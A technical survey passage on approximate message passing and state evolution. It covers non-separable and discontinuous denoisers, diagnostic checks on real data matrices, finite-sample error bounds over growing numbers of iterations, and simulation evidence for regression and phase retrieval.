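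The theorem extends to symmetric matrices that are not orthogonal, under stronger conditions on the size of the entries of their products. It is also expected to hold for update functions that are not polynomials. It does not directly apply to regression matrices, because they are rectangular. Their entries can also be much less regular than those of a Hadamard matrix, as in a table of patients and genetic markers.

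### Update functions that mix coordinates

An image denoiser estimates each pixel from its neighbours, so it does not act on coordinates separately. For Gaussian X, state evolution covers many such functions. The update uses the whole vector, and the error in the recursion becomes an average over coordinates:

τ²ₜ₊₁ = σ² + (1/δ)(1/p) E‖ηₜ(β + τₜZ) − β‖²,

where Z is now a vector of p independent standard normal variables.

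With non-separable denoisers, state evolution can fail for non-Gaussian data matrices, even if their entries are independent. Lovig, Wang and Fan (2025), in *On Universality of Non-Separable Approximate Message Passing Algorithms*, give an example with n = p, no noise and every coefficient equal to 1. The denoiser applies a function g to each coordinate and then multiplies by an orthogonal matrix whose first row and column are constant, such as the Walsh–Hadamard matrix. The first coordinate of its output b₁ is a sum of p terms divided by √p, so its size is about √p. This coordinate multiplies the first column of X in the next residual, which adds entries of order 1 that follow the distribution of the entries of X, up to scale. If the entries of X are ±1/√n, every residual contains a two-valued part and the normal prediction is wrong. State evolution holds with Gaussian entries because this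 part is then normal.

Lovig and colleagues give a condition that excludes such concentration on a few coordinates. They write a polynomial update as a set of tensors, which are arrays with several indices, and bound certain products of them. A Lipschitz function qualifies if suitable polynomials approximate it. They verify the condition for three families of functions:

- Local functions, such as sliding windows over an image, in which each output depends on a bounded number of inputs and each input affects a bounded number of outputs.
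- Functions that apply a sufficiently generic linear map, then a coordinate-wise function, then another linear map.
- Functions that treat β as a matrix and change only its singular values, provided that the singular vectors of the true β are generic.

The second family is useful for correlated features. If the rows of X have a known covariance C, then X = X₀C^(1/2), where X₀ has independent entries. One can run AMP on X₀ to estimate C^(1/2)β, with a denoiser that multiplies by C^(−1/2), applies a coordinate-wise function, and then multiplies by C^(1/2).

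In one simulation, AMP used local smoothing to reconstruct a 150 by 150 pixel image from 21,375 measurements. In another, it recovered a 100 by 150 matrix from 15,000 measurements by soft-thresholding singular values. In both, Gaussian and two-valued measurement matrices gave nearly identical errors, close to those predicted by state evolution.

### Update functions with jumps

A receiver that knows that every coefficient is +1 or −1 may want to round each estimate to the nearer value. For a denoiser that jumps by Δⱼ at the point xⱼ, the corrected Onsager coefficient of Ranasinghe and colleagues is

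ωₜ = (1/δ)[⟨η′ₜ(sₜ)⟩ + Σⱼ Δⱼ f(xⱼ)],

where f is the density of B + τₜZ. Most coordinates of a rounded vector do not respond to a small push on their input, but a few cross the threshold and change by the full jump. The number that cross is proportional to the density there. For rounding to ±1 with both values equally likely, the added term is 2φ(1/τₜ)/τₜ, which is 0.415 at τₜ² = 0.5. At δ = 2 the coefficient is then 0.21, instead of 0 under the usual formula.

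The theorem covers Gaussian X, a positive noise variance, a prior with finite variance and a fixed number of steps. The denoisers may have finitely many jumps but must be fixed in advance, which excludes hard thresholding with a threshold that depends on the measured noise. Computing the density f requires the true prior, and the algorithm can evaluate f at the noise level ‖rₜ‖²/n measured during the run.

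Ranasinghe and colleagues tested rounding on coefficients with eight equally likely values and δ = 2. State evolution predicted a mean squared error of 0.0249 after 12 steps, and the measured error with 8,192 coefficients was within 0.0001 of this. With ωₜ set to its usual value of zero, the error from the sixth step on was larger than if every coefficient had been estimated as zero. At a lower noise level, when ωₜ was computed in advance from the recursion, 7 of 400 runs with 1,024 coefficients failed, but none of 200 runs with 4,096 coefficients did. The rare failures occur because a schedule computed in advance cannot adapt to an unusual run, which is a reason to use the measured noise level instead.

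Another option is to replace each jump with a steep ramp so that the usual formula applies, but the ramp must be wide enough to contain many coordinates of sₜ. If it contains none, the average slope is zero and the correction disappears again.

### Checks on a real data matrix

The quickest checks on a state evolution prediction use only the data matrix X. Once the columns are centred and scaled to length 1, the eigenvalues of XᵀX should lie between (1 − 1/√δ)² and (1 + 1/√δ)², and their histogram should follow the Marchenko–Pastur law. For δ = 2 the range is 0.086 to 2.914. An isolated eigenvalue above this range is a sign that the algorithm may diverge. A rough upper limit for convergence is (1 + a)(1 + a/δ)/a, where a is the average slope of the denoiser. If the whole histogram has a different shape, the ordinary recursion does not apply, and vector AMP with the measured eigenvalues is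 the better choice.

Checking the eigenvalues is not enough, as the example of the matrix that swaps coordinates shows. The squared entries in each row should also sum to about 1/δ, and no entry should be much larger than the rest. Vector AMP also assumes generic singular vectors. With 1,000 coefficients, the largest coordinate of a generic unit vector is about 0.1, so a leading eigenvector with a coordinate of 0.5 suggests that a small group of features vary together.

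One can test a new denoiser by applying it to noisy versions of plausible coefficient vectors and comparing the largest output entry with the largest input entry. If the ratio grows with the problem size, the output is concentrating on a few coordinates, and results for Gaussian matrices may not hold for other matrices.

The most informative check is a simulation on the actual matrix. The analyst draws coefficients from the assumed prior, adds noise, runs the algorithm and compares its error with the prediction at every step. The vector sₜ − β should also look normal, with variance τₜ² and no correlation with β. Repeating the simulation with a Gaussian matrix of the same shape shows how much scatter to expect at that size. For the matrix with eigenvalues 1.9 and 0.1, the simulation would show the error of 0.415, compared with the recursion's prediction of 0.281.

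On the real observations, the analyst can compare ‖rₜ‖²/n with τₜ², but this test is much weaker. In the same example, ‖rₜ‖²/n converges to 0.431, while the predicted value is 0.390, and with 1,000 observations the sampling error alone is 4 to 5%. A wrong prior or a wrong σ² can also cause a gap.

The simulated coefficients are independent of X, but the real ones may not be. Genes that vary together may also act together, so β may point along the leading eigenvectors of XᵀX. These simulations cannot reveal this, but held-out observations can because they depend on the real β. If the entries of X are independent, the average squared error of bₜ on held-out rows should be close to τₜ², with δ computed from the rows used for fitting.

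## Finite data and long runs

Suppose an analyst runs gradient descent for 500 steps on 2,000 observations and wants to know how far to trust the predicted error. Bayati and Montanari's theorem, which extends to gradient descent through the change of variables to AMP, fixes the number of steps and lets the number of observations n go to infinity. It guarantees that the prediction for step 500 is within any given tolerance once n is large enough. But the required n can differ from step to step, and the theorem gives no formula for it, so the analyst can't tell from the theorem whether 2,000 observations are enough or 10⁵⁰ are needed.

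### Two orders of limits

Bayati and Montanari take n to infinity first, then the number of steps. This order justifies predictions for any fixed number of steps on a large enough problem. If a separate argument shows that the iterates approach the fully trained estimator, as with the Lasso, it also gives that estimator's error. The opposite order increases the number of steps while n stays fixed, as in training on a real data set.

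The two orders of limits can give different results. In the example of a data matrix with a small mean, a fluctuation of size 1/√p grew almost threefold at every step when γ = 2. This fluctuation vanishes at any fixed step as p grows, so the recursion is correct in that limit, but for any fixed p it eventually dominates and AMP diverges.

A fixed number of steps is a limitation even when nothing diverges. The recursion in the first worked example gets about four times closer to its limit at each step, so a distance of about 4⁻ᵗ remains after t steps, however large n is. Random fluctuations in the data have size about 1/√n, so the number of steps has to grow in proportion to log n for the remaining distance to fall below them.

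### Bounds for slowly growing numbers of steps

Rush and Venkataramanan (2016), in *Finite Sample Analysis of Approximate Message Passing Algorithms*, proved the first bound that lets the number of steps grow with n. Their setting is the linear model with Gaussian X, light-tailed coefficients and noise, and AMP with Lipschitz denoisers. Let ψ be an error measure such as the squared error. The probability that the average of ψ over the coefficients of bₜ₊₁ differs from its prediction by e or more is at most

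Kₜ exp(−κₜ n e²), with Kₜ = C²ᵗ(t!)¹⁰ and κₜ = 1/(c²ᵗ(t!)²²),

where C and c are unspecified constants. At any fixed step, large deviations become exponentially unlikely as n grows. If t grows too, n has to outpace (t!)²², which it does as long as t grows more slowly than log n / log log n.

The bound is too loose to be a useful numerical guarantee. Since (2!)²² is about 4.2 million, it would require millions of observations at t = 2 even if c were 1. Rush and Venkataramanan did not try to optimise the constants, and they cite simulations in which AMP agrees well with state evolution at a few hundred observations.

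The factorials come from induction. The proof for each step uses the bounds for all earlier steps and loses some accuracy every time, and Rush and Venkataramanan think that no induction can avoid a dependence on t!. The induction also divides by the variance of the new noise at each step, the part that is not a combination of earlier noise. For Bayes AMP this variance is τₜ²(1 − τₜ²/τ²ₜ₋₁), which is 0.177, 0.049 and 0.013 at steps 1, 2 and 3 of the first worked example. The theorem therefore includes a stopping rule that ends the run once the predicted error is very small or has almost stopped improving.

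Cademartori and Rush (2023), in *A Non-asymptotic Analysis of Generalized Approximate Message Passing Algorithms*, obtained exponential bounds over the same horizon for generalised AMP, vector AMP and the version of vector AMP that handles non-linear observations. The singular values of X may follow any bounded distribution, so the matrix can be arbitrarily badly conditioned, but the right singular vectors must be uniformly random. For generalised linear models, the distribution of the observations must also satisfy a log-concavity condition.

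A different kind of proof removes the log log n. *Dimension-Free Bounds for Generalized First-Order Methods via Gaussian Coupling* (Reeves, 2025) builds the algorithm's iterates and the idealised Gaussian process of state evolution from the same random matrix and bounds the distance between them directly. For a fixed number of steps, the length of the difference vector stays bounded as n grows, while the iterates have length of order √n, so the error in a typical coordinate is of order 1/√n. The update functions may mix coordinates and use all earlier iterates. If each function uses only a fixed number of past iterates, the bound remains useful for up to c log n steps, where c is a small enough constant. The bound deteriorates near a fixed point because successive iterates become almost identical, which is also why Rush and Venkataramanan need a stopping rule.

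### Why the error grows with the number of steps

At each step, a finite data set produces a small deviation from the Gaussian model. The next step enlarges or reduces this deviation and adds a new one.

Worst-case bounds assume that the error grows as much as possible at each step. In Reeves's bound, the factor per step is 1 + 4L + L′, where L is the steepest slope of the function whose output is multiplied by X and L′ is the steepest slope of the rest of the update. If both are 1, the factor is 6, which compounds to about 10 million over nine steps. Reeves also gives an example of an algorithm that multiplies the previous iterate by a constant greater than 1 and adds Gaussian noise at each step. Its error grows exponentially even under the best possible coupling. Without further assumptions, therefore, no theorem for general first-order methods can cover more than order log n steps.

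Well-behaved algorithms do much better, because a deviation usually spreads over all coordinates and does not collect where the denoiser is steepest. The average squared slope then matters more than the steepest slope. For AMP in the linear model, each step multiplies the length of a small deviation by about the square root of

(1/δ) E[η′²],

the same quantity that decides whether the iterates settle under a wrong prior. In the first worked example it is 0.719²/2 = 0.26, so each step roughly halves the deviations that it inherits. Even if the deviations from all steps pointed in the same direction, their sum would be at most about twice the size of a single one, however long the run.

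Li and Wei (2023), in *A Non-Asymptotic Framework for Approximate Message Passing in Spiked Models*, proved this kind of stability for low-rank matrix models such as the spiked Wigner model. They write each iterate as a multiple of the true signal, plus a weighted sum of t independent Gaussian vectors, plus a residual. The weights may depend on the Gaussian vectors in complicated ways, but because there are only t of them, even the worst possible weights have an effect of order √(t log n / n). The residual obeys its own recursion and often stays at about √(t/n), up to powers of log n.

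They apply this to recovering a vector of +1s and −1s from noisy products of pairs of its entries, with AMP started from the leading eigenvector of the data. State evolution remains accurate for up to order n/(log n)^c steps, where c is a constant. This limit also depends on how far the signal strength exceeds the level at which the leading eigenvector becomes informative about the vector.

*A non-asymptotic distributional theory of approximate message passing* (2024) extends the method to regression, which Cademartori and Rush had left open. For sparse regression, AMP uses the soft threshold that minimizes the length of the corrected residual at each step, which corresponds to the optimally tuned Lasso. The theorem covers up to order n/log⁴ n steps, and the deviation from the Gaussian model after t steps is at most of order (t log² n / n)^(1/3). After order log n steps, the error of AMP's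 estimate is within order log n / n^(1/3) of its predicted limit. The best earlier bound for the optimally tuned Lasso was log n / n^(1/4). At a million observations, ignoring constants, the new bound is 0.14 and the earlier one is 0.44.

The theorem for sparse regression requires n > 2k log(p/k), where n is the number of observations, p is the number of coefficients, and k is the number of non-zero coefficients. With n = 500 and p = 1,000, k can be at most 116, although AMP can recover up to about 193 non-zero coefficients from noiseless data of this size. The same kind of bound holds for robust regression with the Huber loss over a similar number of steps.

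Leaving out the unknown constants shows how slowly these horizons grow:

| Allowed number of steps | n = 2,000 | n = 1 million | n = 1 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| log n / log log n | 3.7 | 5.3 | 6.8 |
| log n | 7.6 | 13.8 | 20.7 |
| n / log⁴ n | 0.6 | 27 | 5,400 |

None of the three rates reaches 500 steps at n = 2,000. Only the last allows long runs when n is large enough, and it is the smallest at n = 2,000.

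### Algorithms that solve a problem at each step

Many algorithms that statisticians prefer for badly conditioned problems are, like Newton's method, not general first-order methods. *State evolution beyond first-order methods I* (Celentano, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) extends state evolution to a large family of these algorithms when they use the same data at every step.

The proximal point method is a typical example. Each step minimises the training loss plus a penalty on the distance from the current estimate:

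vₖ₊₁ = the minimiser over v of ℓ(Xv) + ‖v − vₖ‖²/(2a).

Here ℓ is the total loss as a function of the fitted values, and a is a step size. A smooth, strongly convex ℓ(Xv) equals the maximum over u of u·Xv − P(u), for a suitable convex function P. The step therefore finds the saddle point of

u·Xv − P(u) + Q(v),

minimising over v and maximising over u, where Q is the distance penalty. Celentano and colleagues call any step of this form a saddle update. Both functions must be smooth and strongly convex, and they may depend on earlier iterates and mix coordinates.

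Several standard methods consist of saddle updates. The prox-linear method replaces a non-linear model by its linear approximation at the current estimate and solves a penalised least-squares problem. With an infinite step size, it becomes the Gauss–Newton method. Alternating minimisation for phase retrieval uses the current estimate to guess the missing signs of the observations and then fits a regression. Expectation-maximisation for mixtures of linear regressions has a similar form. An algorithm may also mix saddle updates with first-order updates.

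The recursion replaces the two products with X by Gaussian vectors and memory terms:

Xvₖ behaves like hₖ − ûₖ, and −Xᵀuₖ behaves like gₖ − v̂ₖ.

With entries of variance 1/n, the covariance between a coordinate of hₖ and the same coordinate of hₗ is E[vₖ·vₗ]/n. For the g's it is E[uₖ·uₗ]/n. The memory term ûₖ is a combination of u₁, …, uₖ, and v̂ₖ is a combination of v₁, …, vₖ. Two sets of equations determine their coefficients:

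E[gₖ·vₗ] = E[uₖ·ûₗ] and E[hₖ·uₗ] = E[vₖ·v̂ₗ].

A first-order update applies its functions to hₖ − ûₖ and gₖ − v̂ₖ. At a saddle point the gradients of the objective vanish, so uₖ and vₖ solve

hₖ − ûₖ = ∇P(uₖ) and gₖ − v̂ₖ = ∇Q(vₖ).

The two-step gradient descent example is a check. After the first step, the estimate is v = 0.5g plus a multiple of β, where g is the Gaussian part of Xᵀy, and the first loss derivative is u = −y. Then E[g·v] = 0.5 × (p/n)‖y‖² = 0.25‖y‖², so û = −0.25y and the fitted value is h + 0.25y, with the same memory term 0.25y as before.

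For a saddle update the equations are circular, since the variance of gₖ depends on uₖ, which depends on gₖ and vₖ. Celentano and colleagues construct an optimisation problem whose optimality conditions are these equations, and use its convexity to prove that they have exactly one solution at each step. A single saddle update gives the known fixed-point equations for penalised M-estimators.

Their finite-sample bound covers T steps, of which s are saddle updates. With probability at least 1 − q, a predicted average differs from the measured one by at most

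C (T!)² [log(10T²/q)/n]^(1/2^max(s,1)).

For first-order updates alone, this is the usual 1/√n rate with a factor that again limits T to fewer than order log n / log log n steps. Each saddle update after the first halves the exponent. With five saddle updates in total, the exponent is 1/32, and n^(−1/32) falls to 0.1 only when n reaches 10³². Celentano and colleagues attribute this to their method of proof, which applies a Gaussian comparison inequality once for each saddle update. The paper has no simulations section, so it does not show how large the gap is at realistic sizes.

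They also give an example showing that the limit of order log n steps is necessary for the general class. The algorithm multiplies a vector alternately by X and Xᵀ and scales it up by a constant factor each round. After T steps, the squared length of the vector deviates from its predicted value by about Cᵀ/√n, for a constant C > 1. With C = 2 and n = 2,000, the deviation reaches 1 after five or six steps.

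### Near a phase boundary

Exact formulas for random Gaussian matrices show how least squares behaves near its boundary at δ = 1. For 2,000 observations with Gaussian noise, the table compares the limiting error δ/(δ − 1) with the exact average error n/(n − p − 1), both in units of σ². The fourth column gives the standard deviation of the error across data sets, as a percentage of the average. The last column gives the predicted number of gradient descent steps of size 0.5 needed to reduce the error in the slowest direction by a factor of e.

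| Coefficients p | Predicted error | Exact average error | Spread between data sets | Steps for the slowest direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 2 | 2.002 | 6% | 23 |
| 1,800 | 10 | 10.05 | 11% | 760 |
| 1,990 | 200 | 222 | 54% | 320,000 |

At p = 1,000, the prediction is excellent on average, and gradient descent converges well within 500 steps, but the error on a single data set can easily differ from the prediction by 6%. At p = 1,990, the error depends mainly on a few very small eigenvalues of XᵀX, which vary greatly between data sets. These eigenvalues also slow gradient descent, so the limiting error tends to be hard to predict in the same problems that need long runs. After only 500 steps, gradient descent has barely moved in the directions of those eigenvalues, and its error is much more predictable than the limiting error.

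The accumulation of deviations has the same effect in sparse regression. With soft thresholding, (1/δ)E[η′²] equals the Onsager coefficient ω, which reaches 1 at the sparsity boundary. In the worked Lasso example, ω is 0.135, and deviations in the same direction add up to at most 1.6 times the size of a single one. At ω = 0.95, they can add up to about 40 times the size of a single one.

Bayes AMP is also sensitive to random fluctuations near its bottleneck. For the sparse Gaussian prior with 40% non-zero coefficients and δ = 0.6, the slowest steps reduce the effective noise by less than 2%, while with 2,000 observations the measured noise level ‖rₜ‖²/n fluctuates by about 3%. A run may therefore stop where the recursion predicts slow progress, and just below the boundary a run may pass the bottleneck by chance.

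### Starting without any information about the signal

In phase retrieval, where β and −β fit the data equally well, a random starting vector has an overlap with β of order 1/√p, which goes to zero as p goes to infinity. State evolution started from zero overlap stays there, so it predicts that AMP learns nothing at any fixed step, which is correct in that limit but misleading for any finite data set.

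Chen, Shen and Xu (2026), in *Approximate Message Passing with Random Initialization for Phase Retrieval*, analysed how AMP escapes. With β scaled so that its average squared entry is 1, each iterate behaves like ρₜβ plus standard Gaussian noise, and at first the overlap follows

ρₜ₊₁ ≈ √(2δ) ρₜ + noise of variance 5/p.

At the start, ρ₀ is of order 1/√p, so the noise is as large as the signal and cannot be ignored. When δ > ½, the factor √(2δ) is greater than 1 and amplifies both.

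At δ = 1, the variance of ρₜ is (6·2ᵗ − 5)/p, and five sixths of the growing term comes from the noise that state evolution neglects. The overlap therefore reaches a size of about 1 after roughly 8 steps when p = 2,000 and 18 steps when p = 2 million. At δ = 0.6, the overlap grows more slowly and takes about 24 steps to reach that size when p = 2,000. These estimates are rough because they extend the early approximation to the end of the escape. The escape starts at a random level, so different runs escape at different times. Predicting a single run requires restarting state evolution from the overlap that the run has reached.

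Chen and colleagues divide the run into three phases. The overlap first grows out of the noise to about n^(−1/4), then grows exponentially to a constant size, and from then on state evolution describes it. The first two phases together take order log n steps. For δ between 0.5 and about 1.13, the correlation between the estimate and β settles at a predicted value, which rises to 0.92 at the upper end. Above 1.13, the correlation gets arbitrarily close to 1 within order log n steps. AMP started from an eigenvector computed from the data has the same two thresholds, because AMP approximately computes the best such eigenvector during the first two phases.

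In the middle range of δ, the theorem covers AMP for up to n^(1/3) steps divided by a constant multiple of log²⁰ n. Ignoring the constant, that number exceeds 1 only when n is above 10¹⁵⁰, so the theorem shows how the number of steps grows with n but gives no useful step count at realistic n. The proof was difficult because the earlier method for regression needed deviations to shrink at each step, and in the escape phase they barely shrink or do not shrink at all. Chen and colleagues also simulated the final correlation at various values of δ, and the results for Gaussian matrices agreed with the predicted diagram. Random-sign matrices gave similar results, although the proof covers only Gaussian X.

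Other models show the same kind of delay. In simulations of a network with two hidden units, *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (2026) found that the time to escape from a small random start grew about linearly with the logarithm of the dimension, while the later descent took nearly the same time in every dimension. In diagonal linear networks, the delay comes from the scale α of the starting weights. *Precise Dynamics of Diagonal Linear Networks* (2025) reports simulations with 200 coefficients in which the training error curves for different small α line up when plotted against time divided by log(1/α). Because α stays fixed as p grows, the fixed-time equations can describe this delay, but not one that grows with log p.

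One remedy is to start gradient descent from an estimate that already has a constant overlap a with β, as *Learning single index model with gradient descent* (2025) does with an eigenvector estimate. The mean-field equations then start from a typical coefficient aB plus Gaussian noise of variance 1 − a², and the path is predictable from the first step.

### Long runs of gradient descent

With many more observations than coefficients, a simpler theory covers long runs from a random start. Han (2025), in *Long-Time Dynamics and Universality of Nonconvex Gradient Descent*, studies models in which each observation depends on one linear combination of the features, with possibly non-convex losses. When n/p is large, gradient descent stays close to a deterministic path

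uₜ = (1 − cₜ)uₜ₋₁ + dₜβ,

where a recursion for two numbers gives cₜ and dₜ. As in the earlier limit of many observations per coefficient, this is gradient descent on the expected loss for Gaussian data, without memory terms. The entries of X need not be Gaussian.

The distance between gradient descent and this path is at most a power of log p times Mₜ, divided by the square root of p or of n/p, whichever is smaller. The factor Mₜ, which measures how much the deviations grow, can increase exponentially in general, and this limits the theory to a small multiple of log p steps. Han describes this range as the best attainable, since non-convex gradient descent can diverge soon afterwards. If the deterministic path converges to β, its progress controls Mₜ, and the theory can stay valid until the algorithm converges. The theory then also covers a random start, because the path keeps the small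 initial overlap instead of replacing it with zero.

For phase retrieval, Han proves that gradient descent from a random start behaves the same way for non-Gaussian entries as for Gaussian ones when n is much larger than p². Experiments at smaller n/p suggest that the distribution of the entries can matter. Han and Xu also have finite-sample results for gradient descent in the proportional regime, but the general conditions under which the mean-field equations stay valid over long runs there are an open problem. Chen and colleagues also leave open which thresholds gradient descent and other first-order methods reach from a random start.

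### Observed gaps in simulations

Published simulations agree with the predictions at sizes where the bounds above guarantee nothing:

| Experiment | n | p | Steps | Gap between prediction and measurement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AMP for Huber regression (Donoho and Montanari) | 1,000 | 200 | 20 | 6% in root mean squared error, one data set |
| AMP with rounding (Ranasinghe and colleagues) | 16,384 | 8,192 | 12 | under 0.5% in mean squared error |
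| Bayes AMP for phase retrieval (Montanari and Wu) | 600 or 1,000 | 400 | 10 | matched the predicted error at every step |
| Logistic regression (Sur and Candès) | 2,000 | 200 | run to convergence | 0.2% in the inflation factor, averaged over 68,000 data sets |
| Logistic regression (Sur and Candès) | 8,000 | 800 | run to convergence | 0.03% in the inflation factor, averaged over 68,000 data sets |
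| AMP for noiseless sparse recovery (Donoho and colleagues) | up to 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | measured boundary followed the predicted curve |

The experiment in the last row comes closest to 500 steps on 2,000 observations, but it tested only whether each run succeeded. The table's step-by-step comparisons stop at 20 steps. By then a stable algorithm has usually almost converged, so further steps would change little.

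In logistic regression, the average gap in the inflation factor over many data sets fell at least as fast as 1/n, from 0.0025 at n = 2,000 to 0.0009 at 4,000 and 0.0003 at 8,000. The variation between individual data sets falls only like 1/√n, so at these sizes it is much larger than the average gap. Chance alone is therefore likely to cause an error of a few per cent on a single data set, even where the average prediction is accurate to three digits.
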